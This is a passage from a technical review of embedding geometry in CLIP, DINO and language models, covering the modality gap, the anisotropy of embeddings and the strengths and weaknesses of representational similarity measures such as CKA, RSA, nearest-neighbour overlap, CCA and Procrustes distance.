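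The pattern across layers also differs between families. XGLM needs thousands of components at every layer. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, the count is down to two at the layer where the languages mix most. Mixing rises through the middle layers and falls again towards the output. The remaining 2 percent of the variance can still hold a complicated surface, so the low count isn't evidence that the intrinsic dimension falls to two. Holmström and colleagues found that much of the information about a text's language had moved into that 2 percent.

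A similarity score that depends mostly on the largest directions will miss such information. When Holmström and colleagues used CKA to compare the languages within each model, all 21 models scored between 0.58 and 0.73, and the score didn't predict how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages. A score based on nearest neighbours in the full space did predict this, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

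Anisotropy isn't necessarily a defect. Bernas and colleagues cite work showing that vectors can't both form tight clusters and spread evenly, and a model that sorts texts into categories needs clusters. But a measure used to compare models must be able to handle the offset and the dominant directions.

### Image vectors in CLIP and DINOv2

Image encoders are usually less anisotropic than language models. The 2023 study of speech and vision models found a low average cosine at every layer of a standard vision transformer. CLIP's vectors are less evenly spread. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured an average cosine of 0.47 for the image vectors of 5,000 COCO pairs and 0.51 for the caption vectors. The caption figure is twice the 0.25 that Wolfe and Caliskan found for sentences, but the two sets of text differ. A more uniform set gives a higher average in the same model,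 and COCO captions all describe everyday photographs, while Wolfe and Caliskan's sentences came partly from news and forums.

CLIP's projection can change the variance spectrum a great deal. If $C$ is the covariance matrix before the projection $W$, the covariance matrix afterwards is

$$C_{\text{after}}=W^{\top}CW$$

Depending on $W$, a direction with little variance can become a high-variance one. DINOv2 has no such step, and its loss directly spreads images apart, so its class tokens should cover more directions than CLIP's, though this is only a prediction from the losses.

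Kitessa and Zhao's "spectral accessibility" test concerns a different kind of spectrum. It uses regression to test for coarse and fine image structure, and they ran it at four stages of two CLIP models and one DINOv2 model. On ImageNet photographs, the average correlation was between 0.26 and 0.38 right after the network had cut the image into patches, rose to between 0.71 and 0.76 around the middle layers, and fell to between 0.52 and 0.60 at the last stage. At the first stage, regression could recover little beyond the coarsest structure, as one would expect when each vector comes from a small patch.

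CLIP's projection hardly changes the average correlation, and it did about as well as a random projection in each of the 12 bands from coarse to fine. In DINOv2, the class token did worse than the patch mean, by about twice as much in the coarser bands as in the finest.

The projection can change the shape of CLIP's space without affecting the result of this regression test. If there is little noise, a regression can read a quantity from a direction that holds 1 percent of the variance as easily as from one that holds 50 percent. Cosines depend mostly on the directions with large variance, so the same change in shape can make a large difference to how well images match captions.

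### The modality gap

CLIP's image and caption vectors share a space after the projection, but they occupy separate regions of it. Liang and colleagues named this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the mean image vector and the mean caption vector:

$$\Delta=\left\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i\right\rVert$$

For CLIP the distance was 0.82, out of a possible 2, since all vectors have length one. Another measure is how often a linear classifier can tell an image vector from a caption vector. A score of 50 percent means that the two kinds mix completely.

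In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 94.4 to 99.9 percent of the squared distance between the mean image and caption embeddings in CLIP and SigLIP models. When images and captions are pooled, this direction also has the greatest variance, so the leading principal component mostly reflects whether an item is an image or a caption. The similarity matrices used to compare CLIP with other models avoid this problem because each contains only images or only captions.

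A simplified case shows why CLIP's loss tolerates a gap. Suppose every image vector has the coordinate $a$ along one direction and every caption vector has $-a$, while the rest of each vector holds the content. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between the content parts of image $i$ and caption $j$, then

$$u_i\cdot v_j=-a^2+(1-a^2)\,c_{ij}$$

The term $-a^2$ is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the loss, which depends only on differences between scores. The factor $1-a^2$ shrinks those differences, but the learned factor $e^t$ can grow to compensate. For a gap of 0.82, $a$ is 0.41, and a 20 percent larger $e^t$ gives exactly the same loss as without a gap.

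This explains how a gap can persist. To find where it comes from, Liang and colleagues first examined the encoders before training. A network with random weights maps its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a type of convolutional network, the average cosine similarity between image embeddings was 0.99, and random noise inputs also produced a cone. Different random weights give different cones, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start out apart.

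Training CLIP on COCO from an ordinary start widened the gap between image and caption vectors from 1.19 to 1.30. When the caption vectors were first rotated onto the image vectors, the gap started at 0.04 and training widened it to 0.75. The starting point therefore affects the size of the gap, but training can produce one even when there is almost none at the start.

Much of the later work concerns the temperature, which is the inverse of $e^t$ and ends up at 0.01 in CLIP. At a low temperature, the loss penalizes small errors heavily. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and caption vectors towards each other and found that this raised the loss at a temperature of 0.01 but lowered it at higher temperatures.

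Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed the difference between images and text by training two image encoders on identical pairs of images. Before training, they shifted the vectors so that both sets started in the same place. After training, a linear classifier could tell the two encoders' vectors apart every time, and they concluded that the contrastive loss creates the gap. But the distance between the means of the two sets was only 0.06, compared with 0.82 for CLIP.

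*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports a large gap in a similar experiment. The two encoders started with identical weights and received differently distorted versions of the same handwritten digit. The distance grew to 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01, but was only 0.07 at 0.09. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 100 percent to about 50 percent at temperatures around 0.09.

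They argue that a low temperature makes the loss from mistakes large. If the right caption has a cosine of 0.50 with an image and a wrong one has 0.52, the loss for that image at a temperature of 0.01 is roughly the difference divided by the temperature, $0.02/0.01=2$. Halving all the differences between cosines halves this value without changing which caption ranks first. So if the encoders can't avoid some mistakes, the loss favours making all captions about equally similar to an image. The captions then form a tight cluster at some distance from the image.

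Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, trace the gap between image and text vectors to captions that leave out most of what is in the picture. The image encoder has no information about which details the caption will mention, so it can't match the caption's vector exactly. They trained models on synthetic pictures of digits that varied in colour, thickness and other attributes, and changed only how many attributes the captions listed. The gap shrank as captions listed more attributes, and when they listed all of them, training closed even a large initial gap. In models trained on web images, the gap was also smaller with whole captions than with captions cut to a half or a quarter.

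These explanations are largely compatible. Mager and colleagues' argument requires mistakes that training can't eliminate, and incomplete captions readily cause them. With Fahim and colleagues' identical images, no mistakes remained, and the distance stayed small. Judging by the experiments, most of the gap probably comes from unavoidable mistakes at a low temperature, with the random start adding to it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) disagrees on theoretical grounds. It attributes the final gap to dimension collapse rather than to the cones or the temperature. In dimension collapse, the vectors of each modality fill only some of the available dimensions.

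### Whether closing the gap helps

Across the 98 models that Schrodi and colleagues examined, those with larger gaps between image and text vectors performed slightly better, if anything. But larger models tend to have both larger gaps and better performance, and the relation seemed to reverse once the researchers controlled for factors such as model size. Removing the coordinates responsible for the gap from a trained model made it perform worse, partly because images and texts have different neighbours. When the researchers ranked classes of objects by similarity, once with image vectors and once with text vectors, about half of all pairs of classes came out in the opposite order on most of the datasets, as often as they would in two random rankings. Shifting one set of vectors towards the other cannot fix this disagreement.

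The effect of changing a trained model also depends on the task. Sharma and Saxena tested several such changes to CLIP and SigLIP on three tasks: classifying images by class names, finding the caption for an image or the image for a caption, and searching a collection that mixes images and captions.

| Operation | Classification accuracy | Image-caption retrieval (mean recall, 0 to 1) | Mixed search (ranking score, 0 to 1) |
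| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the average offset along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction and rescale to length one | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the full mean of each modality and rescale | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Subtracting the offset helps mixed search the most because mixed search hardly works without it. A search for an image's caption returns other images first because they are images, and the ranking score before the subtraction was close to zero. In classification, all the candidates are texts, so the gap doesn't push one kind of item above another. Subtracting the offset from the image still changes each class name's score by a different amount, depending on where the name lies along the gap direction. This changed 27 percent of the predictions, improving some and worsening slightly more.

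Changing the training works better than editing the finished vectors, if the change is small. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) reports that gradually raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.05 during training narrowed the gap and improved retrieval. Mager and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.70 while fine-tuning CLIP on COCO, which nearly eliminated the gap but reduced ImageNet accuracy from 51.9 to 15.5 percent.

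Mager and colleagues had more success with a change to the false pairs in the loss. These pairs normally combine an image with a caption, but they included some that combine two images or two captions, so that moving all images away from all captions lowers the loss less easily. With 1 percent mixing, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.12, ImageNet accuracy rose to 54.0 percent and retrieval stayed the same. With 50 percent mixing, the gap fell to 0.05, but accuracy dropped to 46.3 percent. Fahim and colleagues had reported that adding terms to the loss to spread the vectors out improved classification, but in this test their method lowered ImageNet accuracy to 43.6 percent, although it did narrow the gap.

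## Measures of similarity between two representations

The procedure for comparing DINOv2 with BLOOM produces two tables of vectors, $X$ and $Y$, and their similarity matrices, $K$ and $L$. A similarity measure turns these into one number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 such measures and lists which changes to a space leave each score the same.

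### Which changes should count

Rotating the whole space preserves every distance and angle between items. Uniform scaling multiplies every number in the table by the same factor, and a shift adds the same vector to every item. An invertible linear map is a linear map that another linear map can undo. It may stretch some directions more than others.

Such a stretch can change which items are neighbours. In a space with one direction for shape and one for colour, a red cup is close to a blue cup in shape and to a red car in colour. Stretching the colour direction tenfold may make the red car the red cup's nearest neighbour.

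Researchers disagree about whether a measure should count this as a difference. Klabunde and colleagues cite Raghu and colleagues' argument that it shouldn't, because the network's next linear layer could undo the stretch. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a measure unaffected by all invertible linear maps fails when the vectors have more dimensions than there are items. The DINOv2 and BLOOM tables have 1,536 and 4,096 columns but only 1,024 rows. Unless some rows are linear combinations of others, a linear map can turn one table into the other exactly, even after someone shuffles the captions, so every pair of models would get a perfect score.

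Training can also produce differences of this kind by accident. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two runs of a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, can reach equally good solutions that differ by an invertible linear map. The map depends on the random starting weights. More data doesn't remove the difference, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does. Several of the theory's predictions failed on ordinary trained networks, so it's unclear how far the result extends.

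### Comparing all pairs of items

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks, treats each similarity matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists. The first step is to subtract the mean vector from each table. Without it, the offsets that many models add to all their vectors would fill both matrices with large positive numbers, and almost any two models would look alike. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the matrices after centring, then

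$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

The CKA score ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 only if the matrices are proportional. Linear CKA, the usual version, fills the matrices with inner products. Items far from the mean have the largest inner products, so the score mostly reflects broad structure. To measure fine structure, researchers replace the inner product with $\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. When $\sigma$ is small, this value is close to zero for all but the nearest pairs.

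Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It takes the distance between every pair of items in each space, ranks the distances from shortest to longest, and correlates the two sets of ranks. With $m$ pairs and no ties,

$$\text{RSA}=1-\frac{6\sum_p d_p^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_p$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $p$. The score is 1 if the order is the same in both spaces and −1 if it is reversed. RSA also reflects broad structure, because most pairs in a large collection are not close neighbours. (The original version compared items by the correlation between their coordinates, which a rotation can change. Euclidean distance avoids this problem.)

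### Comparing neighbours

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common:

$$\text{mutual }k\text{-NN}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\right|$$

Here $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in the first space, and $N_k^Y(i)$ is the corresponding set in the second space. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, the score depends only on which items are in the closest 1 percent to each item. A larger $k$ makes the measure coarser.

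The result can depend on how one defines "nearest". Adding the same vector to every point keeps Euclidean distances the same but changes cosines. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that subtracting each model's mean vector and rescaling the resulting vectors to length one consistently raised the agreement between models.

Information imbalance is a graded alternative. For each item $i$, it takes the nearest neighbour in space $A$ and looks up that neighbour's rank in space $B$, called $r_i$ here. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compute it as twice the average rank divided by the number of items:

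$$\text{imbalance from }A\text{ to }B\approx\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i$$

The information imbalance from $A$ to $B$ is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in $A$ are also nearest in $B$, and close to 1 if their ranks in $B$ are random. Suppose an item's nearest neighbour in $A$ is only the fiftieth nearest in $B$, out of 10,000 images. A mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k=10$ counts that neighbour as a miss, but if every item were like this one, the information imbalance would be only 0.01.

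Unlike the other measures here, information imbalance can differ depending on whether it is measured from $A$ to $B$ or from $B$ to $A$. If $A$ encodes shape and colour while $B$ encodes only shape, close neighbours in $A$ are also close in $B$, but close neighbours in $B$ may differ widely in colour and so lie far apart in $A$. The imbalance is therefore lower from $A$ to $B$. Mahaut and Baroni compared DINOv2 with a vision transformer trained to classify images. The imbalance was 0.4 or lower from DINOv2's late layer to the classifier's layers, and 0.6 in the other direction. They concluded that DINOv2's late layers hold information that the classifier lacks.

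### Matching directions

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the coordinates in each space such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the items:

$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\ \text{corr}(Xa,\,Yb)$$

CCA then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the mean of the correlations $\rho_i$. Because CCA allows any weights, applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change the score. The variance along a direction doesn't affect the score either, so noise in a low-variance direction counts as much as the main contrast between the items. SVCCA, a common variant, first uses principal component analysis to drop the lowest-variance directions, usually those that make up the last 1 percent of the variance.

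Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. It turns one cloud of points until it fits the other as well as possible, and measures what is left:

$$d=\min_Q\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}$$

where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the widths differ, columns of zeros can fill out the narrower table. Researchers often centre both tables and scale them to the same total size first, since otherwise a shift or a change of scale alters the distance. Procrustes distance and CCA both involve fitting a map, but only to obtain a score. Maps that translate vectors from one model to another are a separate subject.

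| Measure | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by uniform scaling | Unchanged by a shift | Unchanged by any invertible linear map | What it mainly reflects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Broad structure, especially directions with large variance |
| RSA (Euclidean distance) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The order of all distances |
| Mutual k-NN | Yes | Yes | With Euclidean distance | No | Fine structure, at a scale set by $k$ |
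| Information imbalance | Yes | Yes | With Euclidean distance | No | Fine structure, in one direction |
| Mean canonical correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared linear content, regardless of distances |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | After normalising | After centring | No | Broad structure |

Uniform scaling is different from scaling each item's vector to length one, which can change all of these scores.

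### Four items, three scores

Suppose an image encoder and a language model each give a single number to four items. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Image value | Text value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | −4 | −2 |
| Dog | −2 | −4 |
| Bus | 1 | 5 |
| Train | 5 | 1 |

The mutual 1-nearest-neighbour score is the fraction of items that have the same nearest neighbour in both spaces. In the image space, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, the bus's nearest neighbour is the dog, and the train's is the bus. In the text space, the cat and the dog are again each other's nearest neighbours, but the bus's nearest neighbour is the train, and the train's is the cat. Two of the four items, the cat and the dog, have the same nearest neighbour in both spaces, so the score is 0.5.

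Both columns add up to zero, so they need no centring for linear CKA. Each entry of $K$ is a product of two image values and each entry of $L$ is a product of two text values. The sum in the numerator is therefore the square of

$$(-4)(-2)+(-2)(-4)+(1)(5)+(5)(1)=26$$

The squared image values add up to 46, as do the squared text values. CKA is $26^2/(46\times46)=676/2116$, or about 0.32.

RSA needs the distances for all six pairs:

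| Pair | Image distance (rank) | Text distance (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat, dog | 2 (1) | 2 (1) | 0 |
| Cat, bus | 5 (4) | 7 (5) | 1 |
| Cat, train | 9 (6) | 3 (2) | 16 |
| Dog, bus | 3 (2) | 9 (6) | 16 |
| Dog, train | 7 (5) | 5 (4) | 1 |
| Bus, train | 4 (3) | 4 (3) | 0 |

The last column adds up to 34, which gives

$$1-\frac{6\times34}{6\times35}=\frac{1}{35}\approx0.03$$

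RSA is almost zero because of two pairs. The cat and the train are farthest apart in the image space but second closest in the text space, and for the dog and the bus it is the other way round. These two pairs contribute 32 of the 34 points in the sum of squared rank differences. CKA is higher because both models put the animals on the negative side and the vehicles on the positive side, which makes all four products in the sum positive. The close pair of cat and dog raises the neighbour score, and a missed neighbour lowers it by the same amount whether it has moved slightly or to the far end of the space.

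The three numbers aren't on a common scale. Randomly shuffling the text values would give an average of 1/3 for both the neighbour score and CKA, but 0 for RSA, so a neighbour score or CKA of 0.32 is no evidence of similarity here.

### When the order agrees but the distances don't

A perfect CKA score means that all distances in one space are proportional to those in the other. The distances then have the same order in both spaces, so RSA and the neighbour score are also perfect (as long as no two distances are equal). Shi and colleagues point out that the reverse isn't true. Applying an increasing function to all distances preserves their order and every item's neighbours, but it can lower CKA.

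Different training losses could cause such a distortion. Shi and colleagues analysed an idealised case in which two models learn the same relation between items, one with a contrastive loss of the kind CLIP uses and the other with a variant called the spectral contrastive loss. If the first model learns a squared distance $D$, then with enough data the second learns

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/2t}\right)$$

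where $t$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.73. The larger one was four times the smaller and is now only 2.2 times as large. The neighbours agree completely, and so does RSA, but CKA stays below 1.

Bangachev and colleagues note that Huh and colleagues, in their work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, saw agreement rise with model performance when they measured neighbour overlap, but found only a very weak trend with CKA. A distortion like this may be one reason for the difference, though CKA also has weaknesses of its own.

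### Dominant directions

Let $\lambda_i$ be the variances along the principal directions of one space and $\mu_j$ those of the other. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the items' positions along these directions, scaled to length one. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

CKA weights each match between two directions by the product of their variances. Suppose both models have five directions, with variances of 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1. The directions with the largest variance match perfectly, and the other four have nothing in common. CKA is then $8100/8136$, or about 0.996, while the mean canonical correlation is 0.2, because one direction in five matches. The matching term in Procrustes distance is 0.9 out of a possible 1, after both tables are scaled to the same total size.

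CKA can therefore be almost perfect when two models differ in most of what they encode. Qwen3-8B, with its two dominant directions, comes close to this case. The problem also appears within a single model. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Ding and colleagues that removing low-variance directions can make a classifier trained on the vectors much less accurate while barely changing CKA.

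### Outliers and small samples

A single item can also have too much influence. Davari and colleagues proved what happens to linear CKA if one takes a set of vectors, copies it, and moves one item in the copy farther and farther away. For an item $x$ in a centred set of $n$ items, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{\text{average squared length}}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}}$$

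where PR is the participation ratio, the estimate of the number of dimensions in use. With 1,024 items, a participation ratio of 25 and an item of typical length, the limit is $5/1023$, or about 0.005. The other 1,023 items haven't moved at all. The mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score would typically fall only from 1 to about 0.998, because an item appears in ten neighbour lists on average.

Moving a whole group of items can have a similar effect. If a flat boundary separates two classes, pushing them farther apart lowers CKA, and this can be done without changing how a classifier sorts them. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to raise or lower their CKA scores with little change in behaviour. Scaling every vector to length one, as Huh and colleagues did, limits how far away an outlier can be.

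A few unusual items can also raise CKA. Davari and colleagues describe work by Nguyen and colleagues on large image models whose late layers all looked very similar. A small number of dominant images with shared characteristics caused most of that similarity.

CKA is also too high when there are few items and many dimensions. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), it approaches 1 even for random, unrelated tables as the ratio of dimensions to items grows. A debiased version corrects this and can take values from −1 to 1. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes another variant, which first approximates the curved surface the data lie on.

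Finally, subtracting CKA from 1 doesn't give a true distance. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so two models that are both close to a third can't be very far from each other. Suppose model A encodes only colour, model C encodes only shape, and model B encodes both with equal variance. If colour and shape are uncorrelated, CKA is 0.71 between A and B and between B and C, but 0 between A and C. Subtracting these values from 1 gives 0.29, 0.29 and 1, which breaks the triangle inequality because 1 is more than 0.29 + 0.29. This makes 1 − CKA a poor basis for mapping or clustering many models. Procrustes distance does obey the triangle inequality.

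### Testing the measures on known cases

Nobody knows how similar CLIP and a language model truly are, so comparing them can't show which similarity measure is right. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests 24 measures on language models, image models and networks for graph data, using cases designed so that there is good reason to expect a particular answer.

Two of the six tests use the models' predictions. They compare ten models trained identically except for their random seeds, and check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their predictions for individual items.

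The other four tests build the answer into the training or the architecture:

- Some models learned from correct labels and others from labels that were partly or wholly random.
- Some training sets contained an artificial clue that gave away the label, with varying reliability.
- Some models trained on altered versions of the inputs, with varying amounts of alteration.
- Within one network, layers close together should be more similar than layers far apart.

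In the first three tests, models trained the same way should be more similar to each other than to models trained differently. The score for these tests is the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a measure separates the groups perfectly. The layer test and the two prediction tests use rank correlations.

The table gives selected results for BERT on film reviews (before the slash) and for ResNet18, a convolutional network, on photographs from ImageNet (after the slash).

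| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Neighbour overlap | SVCCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.23 / 0.06 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 | −0.08 / 0.29 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.21 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.55 |
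| Altered inputs | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.40 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.20 |

Neighbour overlap here is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. If half of each list is shared, the mutual score is 1/2 and the Jaccard similarity is 1/3. On BERT, neighbour overlap was the best of these five measures at detecting artificial clues and the worst at detecting random labels.

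Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models but eighth for image models, where neighbour overlap did best. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out.

Preprocessing also made a large difference. On the random-label test with BERT, Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when the tables were scaled to the same total size and 0.86 when they were only centred. The overall size of the vectors apparently carried information about whether a model had memorised random labels.

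These rankings are only a rough guide for comparing CLIP or DINOv2 with a language model. ReSi has no test that compares an image model with a text model, and all its models were trained or fine-tuned for classification. Apart from its layer-order test, ReSi uses only the last layer. Its expected answers may sometimes be wrong, since two models that behave identically can still work differently inside.

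### Choosing a measure

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score suits questions about which items a model treats as most alike, as in search. It is also a reasonable choice for predicting how well an image encoder will work with a language model, if one first evens out the spread of the directions, as Yang and colleagues did.

Linear CKA is a sensible choice for comparing the broad layout of a collection, such as whether both models separate animals from vehicles. It is best to use the debiased version, look for outliers, and check how much of the variance the largest directions hold. RSA is better if only the order of the distances should matter. Information imbalance can show whether one model's space contains distinctions that another's lacks. CCA can show whether two spaces hold the same linear information regardless of scale, but it needs many more items than dimensions, which rules it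 out for most of the comparisons between image encoders and language models described so far.

The choice of measure may matter less for ranking pairs of image models by similarity. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compares 64 image models and reports high correlations between linear CKA, CKA with a narrow kernel, and RSA. But high correlations don't make the scores interchangeable, and the correlations may not hold for comparisons between image and text models.

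When neighbour overlap and CKA give conflicting results, a further test can help explain why. If neighbour overlap is high and CKA is low, RSA is a useful next step. A high RSA score means that the distances between items are in nearly the same order in both representations, so the representations differ mainly in how those distances are stretched. If RSA is low too, the two representations probably contain the same small groups of similar items but arrange those groups differently. If CKA is high and neighbour overlap is low, a few high-variance directions may account for most of the measured similarity. Removing them and computing CKA again will show whether anything else matches.

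## How CLIP and DINOv2 represent the same images differently

To separate the effect of captions from that of the training images, Liu and colleagues trained one encoder of each kind on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images. Only CLIP received the captions. Both encoders were Base vision transformers with 16-pixel patches, trained for 20 passes through the data with the same optimiser and learning rate.

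The image-only encoder was the original DINO, not DINOv2. Both methods train a student network to match a teacher network, but DINOv2 adds two loss terms. One trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student, and the other pushes apart images whose representations are close together.

### Equal on ImageNet, far apart on cars

Liu and colleagues froze the two encoders and trained a linear classifier on their vectors. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

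| Test | CLIP | DINO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of ten kinds of object) | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flowers (flower species) | 78.7 | 80.7 |

The encoders are almost equal on ImageNet, but CLIP is 20.6 points ahead on car models. Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps an encoder separate categories that look alike. The flower results don't fit this conclusion. Perhaps captions help mainly when a name depends on inconspicuous details. A caption often gives a car's make and model, so CLIP's loss pulls together images of a red and a silver car of the same model. DINO's loss only pulls together crops of the same photograph, so it doesn't connect the two cars. Flower species often differ in colour and petal shape, which an encoder can learn without names.

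The small training set doesn't seem to explain the gap on cars. The released CLIP scored 80.8 percent on the same test and the released DINO scored 61.2 percent, a gap of 19.6 points.

Oquab and colleagues report that DINOv2 scored 14.8 points higher than DINO on Stanford Cars and only 4.7 points lower than OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The 20-point gap therefore applies to DINO, not DINOv2. The new loss terms, the larger model and the extra images of cars in the training set could each explain the improvement. According to *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025), DINOv2's training set includes a million web images retrieved because they resembled the photographs in Stanford Cars, and a million more for each of several similar tests, such as those for aircraft, pets and birds.

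### Image pairs on which the encoders disagree

To understand the scores, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of training images that one encoder places close together and the other far apart. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other.

The image pairs that were close only in CLIP showed the same kind of object, or contained the same written text, in different styles and settings. Those close only in DINO shared colours or a visual style. DINO was also less affected by changes in an object's orientation. Liu and colleagues summarise this as a difference between high-level meaning and low-level appearance.

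This method picks out extreme cases, and a handful of examples doesn't show how common they are. Its fixed thresholds are also a problem, because a shared offset can make a similarity of 0.8 ordinary in one encoder and exceptional in the other. Ranking the pairs within each encoder would have avoided this.

Liu and colleagues also ran a numerical check on two small sets of images, one of single letters and digits and the other of simple patterns such as grids, dots and checks. The table gives the average cosine similarity between different images in each set.

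| Images | CLIP | DINO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters and digits | 0.713 | 0.877 |
| Patterns | 0.497 | 0.478 |

A lower value means the encoder keeps the images further apart. CLIP separates letters much better than DINO. The difference on patterns is only 0.019, which is weak support for the claim that DINO is more sensitive to visual structure. Still, an offset can't easily explain both rows, because it would raise both averages in the same encoder. From patterns to letters, the average rises by 0.216 in CLIP and by 0.399 in DINO, so DINO does seem to treat different letters as near-duplicates.

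### Reading text in images

The difference with letters also appears when the encoders are connected to a language model. Liu and colleagues did this using LLaVA-1.5, in which a small network converts image vectors into inputs for the language model. They tested each encoder on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions about images, first with Vicuna-7B as the language model and then with the newer Qwen2-7B. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

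| Questions | CLIP + Vicuna | DINO + Vicuna | CLIP + Qwen2 | DINO + Qwen2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Reading text | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |

With Vicuna as the language model, CLIP is 7.5 points ahead on reading text and about level on everything else. With Qwen2, CLIP is only 3.8 points ahead on reading text, but it is also 3.9 points ahead on general questions. So the gaps depend both on the encoders and on what the language model can do with their vectors.

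CLIP reads text better but has no advantage on documents and charts, probably because the encoders received images of 224 × 224 pixels, too small for most of the text on a page to be legible. Fan and colleagues found that raising the resolution of one of their image-only encoders from 224 to 518 pixels increased its score on text and charts from 39.4 to 55.1.

CLIP is better at reading text in images because its training rewards it. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that roughly half of CLIP's training images contain text, and that most of those images' captions repeat it. An encoder that can read the text can easily match such an image to its caption. DINO's training offers no comparable reward for telling one word from another.

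### The same comparison with billions of images

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that 10 million images is a small training set by current standards. Fan and colleagues compared the two approaches at a much larger scale, using DINOv2's training method instead of DINO's. They trained encoders with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of OpenAI's method for collecting CLIP's data, giving captions only to the CLIP models. They then connected each encoder to Llama 3 8B and tested it on 16 sets of questions, four of which involve reading text, documents or charts.

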